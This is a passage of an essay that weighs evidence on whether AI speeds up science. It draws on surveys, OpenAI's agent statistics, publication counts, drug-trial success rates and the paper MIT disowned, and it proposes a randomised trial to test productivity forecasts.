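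About half of the scientists also said that AI encouraged them to pursue safer projects. If they are right, some of the hours AI saves are going into research that would matter less even if it succeeded.

The survey has no comparison group, and Google recruited the scientists through online panels, which may attract heavy users of AI. This selection problem is worse in studies of one company's users. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academics who had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Of those who answered a survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but people who expect no benefit from AI seldom sign up for such a plan. The study's message logs are better evidence. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages, and after about a third of their requests, scientists followed up to clarify,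 check or revise the answer.

A similar pattern holds in industry. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* cites a 2026 survey in which 54% of 300 industry leaders said AI was most useful for regulatory documents, and 1% chose laboratory work. Preparing these documents faster could shorten projects somewhat, but it would not speed up experiments.

### OpenAI's figures on its own research

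OpenAI publishes the most detailed figures on AI research itself. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that the company's research staff used 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agents' work for every day of human work. The number of experiments per researcher, counting only researchers who ran experiments, reached a record in August.

As these figures show, research productivity (progress divided by effort) depends on how we count agent days. If each agent day counts as much as a human day, effort is 4.1 times human labour alone, so productivity has fallen unless progress is at least 4.1 times as fast. If only human days count, any speed-up raises productivity. Forecasters therefore have to choose one definition of effort and keep to it.

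OpenAI notes that its computing power has also grown a great deal since 2025, which could explain much of the record. The relation is

experiments per researcher = computing power for experiments ÷ (researchers × computing power per experiment)

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025. If, for example, the number of researchers rose by half and the average experiment needed twice as much computing power, experiments per researcher would rise by a third without any help from agents. OpenAI has not published the figures needed to separate the effect of agents from the effect of more computing power.

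In August, OpenAI moved work on its Astra model to more secure systems, and the computing power that Astra-class models used in reinforcement learning fell by 59% in a week. Researchers gave other models 17% more computing power, which offset about 85% of the fall. They apparently had plenty of other experiments ready to run. This suggests, though one week is thin evidence, that computing power limits the number of experiments more than people's time does.

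Two months later, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reported how often agents finished research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI's estimate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

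Part of the gain could come from a change in which tasks researchers give to agents, as OpenAI acknowledged, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Suppose agents succeed at 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. If easy tasks went from 5% of the total to 43%, the overall success rate would double from 23% to 46% with no improvement in the agents. The models did improve a great deal over those months, so the mix of tasks probably explains only part of the rise. If researchers now give agents harder tasks of the same length, the rise could instead understate how much the agents improved.

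These data contradict some forecasts of AI's abilities. Forecasters often use the task horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares OpenAI's internal data from June to October with two well-known projections, which rely on test scores or on a scenario of very fast progress. At an 80% success rate, the horizon on real research tasks grew far more slowly than either projection. Test designers prefer tasks that a computer can mark, but everyday research includes many tasks that a computer can't mark.

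OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. Someone willing to work with 70% of the computing power to keep the agents values them about as much as 43% more computing power, since 100 is 43% more than 70. By the same calculation, the staff answer values the agents about as much as 67% more staff. These are opinions too, but researchers probably answer more carefully when asked what they would give up than when asked how many hours they save.

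Measures of research results have risen much less than measures of research activity. Infobae reports that the average researcher's use of agents, measured in working time, grew 11-fold between May and October. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's models gained 16.4 points a year on its internal capabilities index after August 2025. Epoch AI's similar index has risen 14 points a year since late 2024. Taken at face value, OpenAI's rate is 17% higher, but the two indexes combine different tests. Researchers also did much of the work behind those gains before agents became common, so the full effect of agents may not have appeared yet.

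OpenAI's progress in the first stage of training, when large models learn to predict text, accelerated steeply in 2026. The company credits mainly long-term research and investment in computing power, and automation only in part, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Researchers who worked on this stage of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, attributed every central idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some described developing ideas in conversation with the company's coding assistant. OpenAI has an interest in appearing both advanced and responsible, but a company that wanted to exaggerate automation would probably not have credited people with all the central ideas for GPT-6 Astra.

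### Papers and software

The number of scientific papers is one of the worst measures of research productivity, though it is the easiest to find. AI Snake Oil's *Could AI slow science?* reports that annual publications grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, or about 5.5% a year, while progress by the measures it considers was constant or slowing. It predicts that AI will widen the gap between publications and progress by speeding up paper production without removing the obstacles to understanding.

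A study in Nature covered 41 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers and received 4.84 times as many citations as those who did not, according to Bug.hr's *AI alati ubrzavaju znanstvene karijere, ali sužavaju teme istraživanja*. They also became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But research that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics, and researchers engaged with one another's work 22% less.

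AI almost certainly did not cause the whole threefold difference. Scientists who adopt new methods early may already have larger teams, more data and more ambition. The study also counts decades of older machine learning as AI, so it is weak evidence about today's language models and agents. AI is most useful where large datasets exist, which may partly explain the narrower range of topics.

Persuasion's *The Real Reason Science Is Broken* describes a study in *Science* of over two million preprints, papers that researchers post before peer review. Researchers who used a language model posted 36 to 60% more preprints. Papers with more complex writing used to be more likely to be published, but among papers written with AI, they were less likely to be. Polished prose used to be a sign of careful work, and AI has made it easy to produce. A rise in papers after 2023 is therefore weaker evidence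 of progress than the same rise would have been before.

Researchers have studied AlphaFold more than most scientific AI, but Innovation Growth Lab (2025) noted in its study of AlphaFold that robust evidence of AI's effects on the scientific system as a whole is limited.

In software, researchers can compare an early measure, such as coding activity, with a later one, such as releases, within a few months. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. A forecaster would have reported a speedup of up to 2.8 times based on coding activity, but only 1.3 times based on releases.

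Amdahl's law can explain this pattern. If coding made up 36% of the work in a release and went 2.8 times as fast, while design, testing and everything else stayed the same, releases would become 1.3 times as frequent. Even instant coding would make them only 56% more frequent than before the speedup. The 36% was chosen to fit the two results, not measured. Releases might also have grown larger or better, though better software should have attracted more downloads.

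*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) reports a more favourable result. It followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise, which is good evidence that the extra code worked. But the company had made output a target, which gave developers a reason to split their work into smaller changes, and the study's main measure does not show how much customers gained.

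### Validated results and drugs in trials

The clearest rise in validated results comes from mathematics. DeBardeleben cites the degree–diameter problem, which involves finding the largest network in which each point has a limited number of links and any two points are only a few steps apart. Volunteers keep a table of the best known answers for 126 versions of the problem. Between January and 7 October 2026, 192 records were replaced, across 80 of the versions. A computer can check each new network exactly, so these are real improvements. The history of older records is incomplete, and nobody has established how many of the new ones came from AI, but the jump coincided with much stronger AI systems.

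In biology, a hypothesis needs laboratory work before it counts as validated. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes how the microbiologist José Penadés and his team spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads resistance to antibiotics. Before they published, Penadés put the problem to Co-Scientist, an AI agent from Google DeepMind. Within two days it listed their explanation first among five. The team knew that this explanation was right because they had already done the experiments. If they had had the list at the start, they could have avoided years of pursuing wrong ideas, but they would still have had to run the tests.

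Drug trials make the delay much longer. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024) counted the AI-discovered molecules that had finished each phase. Phase 1 trials mainly test safety, usually in a few dozen people, and phase 2 trials test for signs that the drug works.

| Phase | AI-discovered molecules that succeeded | Success rate | Range consistent with chance | Usual rate for the industry |
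|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 21 of 24 | 88% | 68 to 97% | 40 to 65% |
| Phase 2 | 4 of 10 | 40% | 12 to 74% | About the same |

The phase 1 result suggests that AI helps chemists design molecules that the body tolerates, although companies may also have chosen unusually well-understood targets for their first AI drugs. The phase 2 result comes from ten trials, which are too few to tell whether AI is useless for finding drugs that work or nearly doubles the success rate.

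According to the industry group BIO, about 52% of drugs passed phase 1 between 2011 and 2020, 29% of those passed phase 2, 58% of those passed phase 3, and regulators approved 91% of those. Of 100 drugs that entered trials, about eight reached the market. Raising the phase 1 rate to 88% and changing nothing else gives about 13. Getting 1.7 times as many drugs to market would be very valuable, but no single drug would arrive any sooner. The gain would shrink if the extra drugs that passed phase 1 did worse than average in phase 2.

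The most advanced test so far is rentosertib, the drug for lung scarring whose discovery took 18 months instead of the usual five to six years. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, chose it as a candidate in early 2021. In a phase 2 trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. The trial was short and had fewer than 20 patients in each group, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

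Insilico treated the first phase 3 patient on 9 September 2026. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well, according to the company's *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*. The whole path from discovery to approval would then take 10 to 11 years, compared with about 13.5 to 15.5 years with an ordinary discovery stage. Making discovery more than three times as fast would therefore make the whole project only about 1.4 times as fast.

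According to BIO's figures, about 52% of drugs that enter phase 3 are eventually approved, so if rentosertib fails at this stage, that will be only slight evidence against AI drug discovery. If it succeeds on schedule, it will reach the market just in time to count towards LEAP's forecast of drug sales in 2030.

### Productivity across the economy

Economists measure an economy's technology by total factor productivity. Noahpinion's *A golden age of science is coming* is optimistic about AI but says it is far too early to judge its effect on this measure. Suppose technology improves by 1.25% a year and, to invent a figure, the measured rate typically varies by 1.5 percentage points from year to year for unrelated reasons. It would then take about six years of data to distinguish a doubling of the underlying rate from chance, and 144 years to distinguish a rise of a fifth.

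Research productivity for the whole economy, which Bloom and colleagues measured, is also hard to measure because the average ability of researchers changes. Noahpinion quotes Ekerdt and Wu's estimate that the expansion of research lowered the average ability of American researchers by 37 to 53%. A measure that only counts researchers therefore overstates how much harder ideas have become to find. AI agents will make research effort even harder to measure, because their abilities change every few months.

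Forecasts based on AI's effect on individual tasks need large corrections before they can be applied to the whole economy. Anthropic first estimated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that accounting for tasks at which its Claude models fail lowered the estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2 points, and accounting for essential tasks that AI can't speed up lowered it further, to between 0.6 and 0.8. Together, the corrections removed about 60% of the original estimate. The data came from November 2025, and newer models fail less often, so the first correction should by now be smaller, but better models would shrink the second much less. Forecasts that start from the hours AI saves scientists should include both corrections.

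### The paper MIT disowned

In November 2024, an MIT doctoral student in economics posted a paper that seemed to settle much of this. It described a large American company that gave 1,018 of its scientists an AI tool for designing materials, with teams receiving it in random order. Scientists with the tool reportedly discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product prototypes. According to the paper, the best scientists gained most because they were better at judging which of the tool's suggestions to test.

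On paper, the design was excellent. The random order provided a comparison group, and the study tracked outcomes from new materials to prototypes. Two prominent MIT economists praised the study, newspapers covered it, and others soon cited it in their arguments. *A new golden age of discovery* (2024), a Google DeepMind essay on AI and science, links to it.

In January 2025, a computer scientist with experience in materials science told the two economists that he doubted the study. They took the matter to MIT, which carried out a confidential review. In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data's origin or reliability, or in the truth of the research. It asked that the site hosting the paper take it down and that the economics journal reviewing it stop considering it. By then the student had left the university. MIT cited privacy law and did not publish its evidence, so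 outsiders can't tell exactly what was wrong.

Forecasts should not use any of the paper's numbers. Its influence is harder to remove, because a forecaster may rely on an essay or survey that relied on the paper. Any estimate from 2024 or 2025 that AI raises scientists' discoveries by about 40% is worth tracing to its source. The episode removes the randomised evidence that many people thought they had, which leaves the question of whether AI helps materials scientists as open as it was before November 2024. It is not evidence that AI fails to help them.

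The paper had warning signs from the start. It did not name the company, nobody else could examine the data, and a single student had apparently obtained detailed records on over a thousand scientists. These were good reasons to wait for a second study before relying on the first, although they did not prove anything, since economists often work with confidential company data.

### A better test

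In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that AI forecasters have few resolved predictions from which to judge their methods, and recommend systematically comparing models' predictions with what happens. For science, a good comparison requires a prediction stated in advance, a comparison group, and an outcome beyond the step that AI automates.

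Suppose a funder supports research groups that design proteins to change how cells behave. It randomly chooses half of the groups and pays for them to use AI agents and an automated laboratory. The other half get the same amount of money to spend as they like, including on ordinary AI tools. If the budgets were unequal, the trial would partly measure the effect of extra money, which is the problem with OpenAI's count of experiments.

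After two years, an outside laboratory counts the proteins that change cells in the intended way, without knowing which groups had the agents. Counting designs, or even proteins that bind to their targets, would overstate the agents' effect, because AI speeds up those earlier steps most.

The number of groups depends on the size of the effect:

groups needed on each side ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ expected difference)²

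Suppose an ordinary group produces an average of four working proteins in two years, with a standard deviation of four. A study would need 16 groups on each side of the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling. With the same chance of detection, a 50% gain would take 64 groups on each side, and a 20% gain would take 400. Small studies can therefore test forecasts of large gains, but testing forecasts of small gains would take a very large programme.

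Forecasters should write down their predictions before the trial starts. Someone who believes that AI speeds up only the thinking, and that thinking takes a third of research time, should predict a speedup of at most 1.5 times. Someone who expects 10% of the time to be unavoidable waiting and everything else to go five times as fast should predict a speedup of about 3.6 times. With 64 groups on each side, the trial's result would clearly favour one of these predictions.

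The comparison could still exaggerate the gain if groups with agents fill up a shared facility and slow down the others, so it may be better to assign whole institutes rather than individual groups. Groups with agents might also spend the first year learning to use the equipment, so the funder should count again after five years and check how many of the proteins other scientists have used. Because the boldest forecasts are about AI far more capable than today's, the funder would also need to repeat the trial with newer systems and see whether the gain grows.
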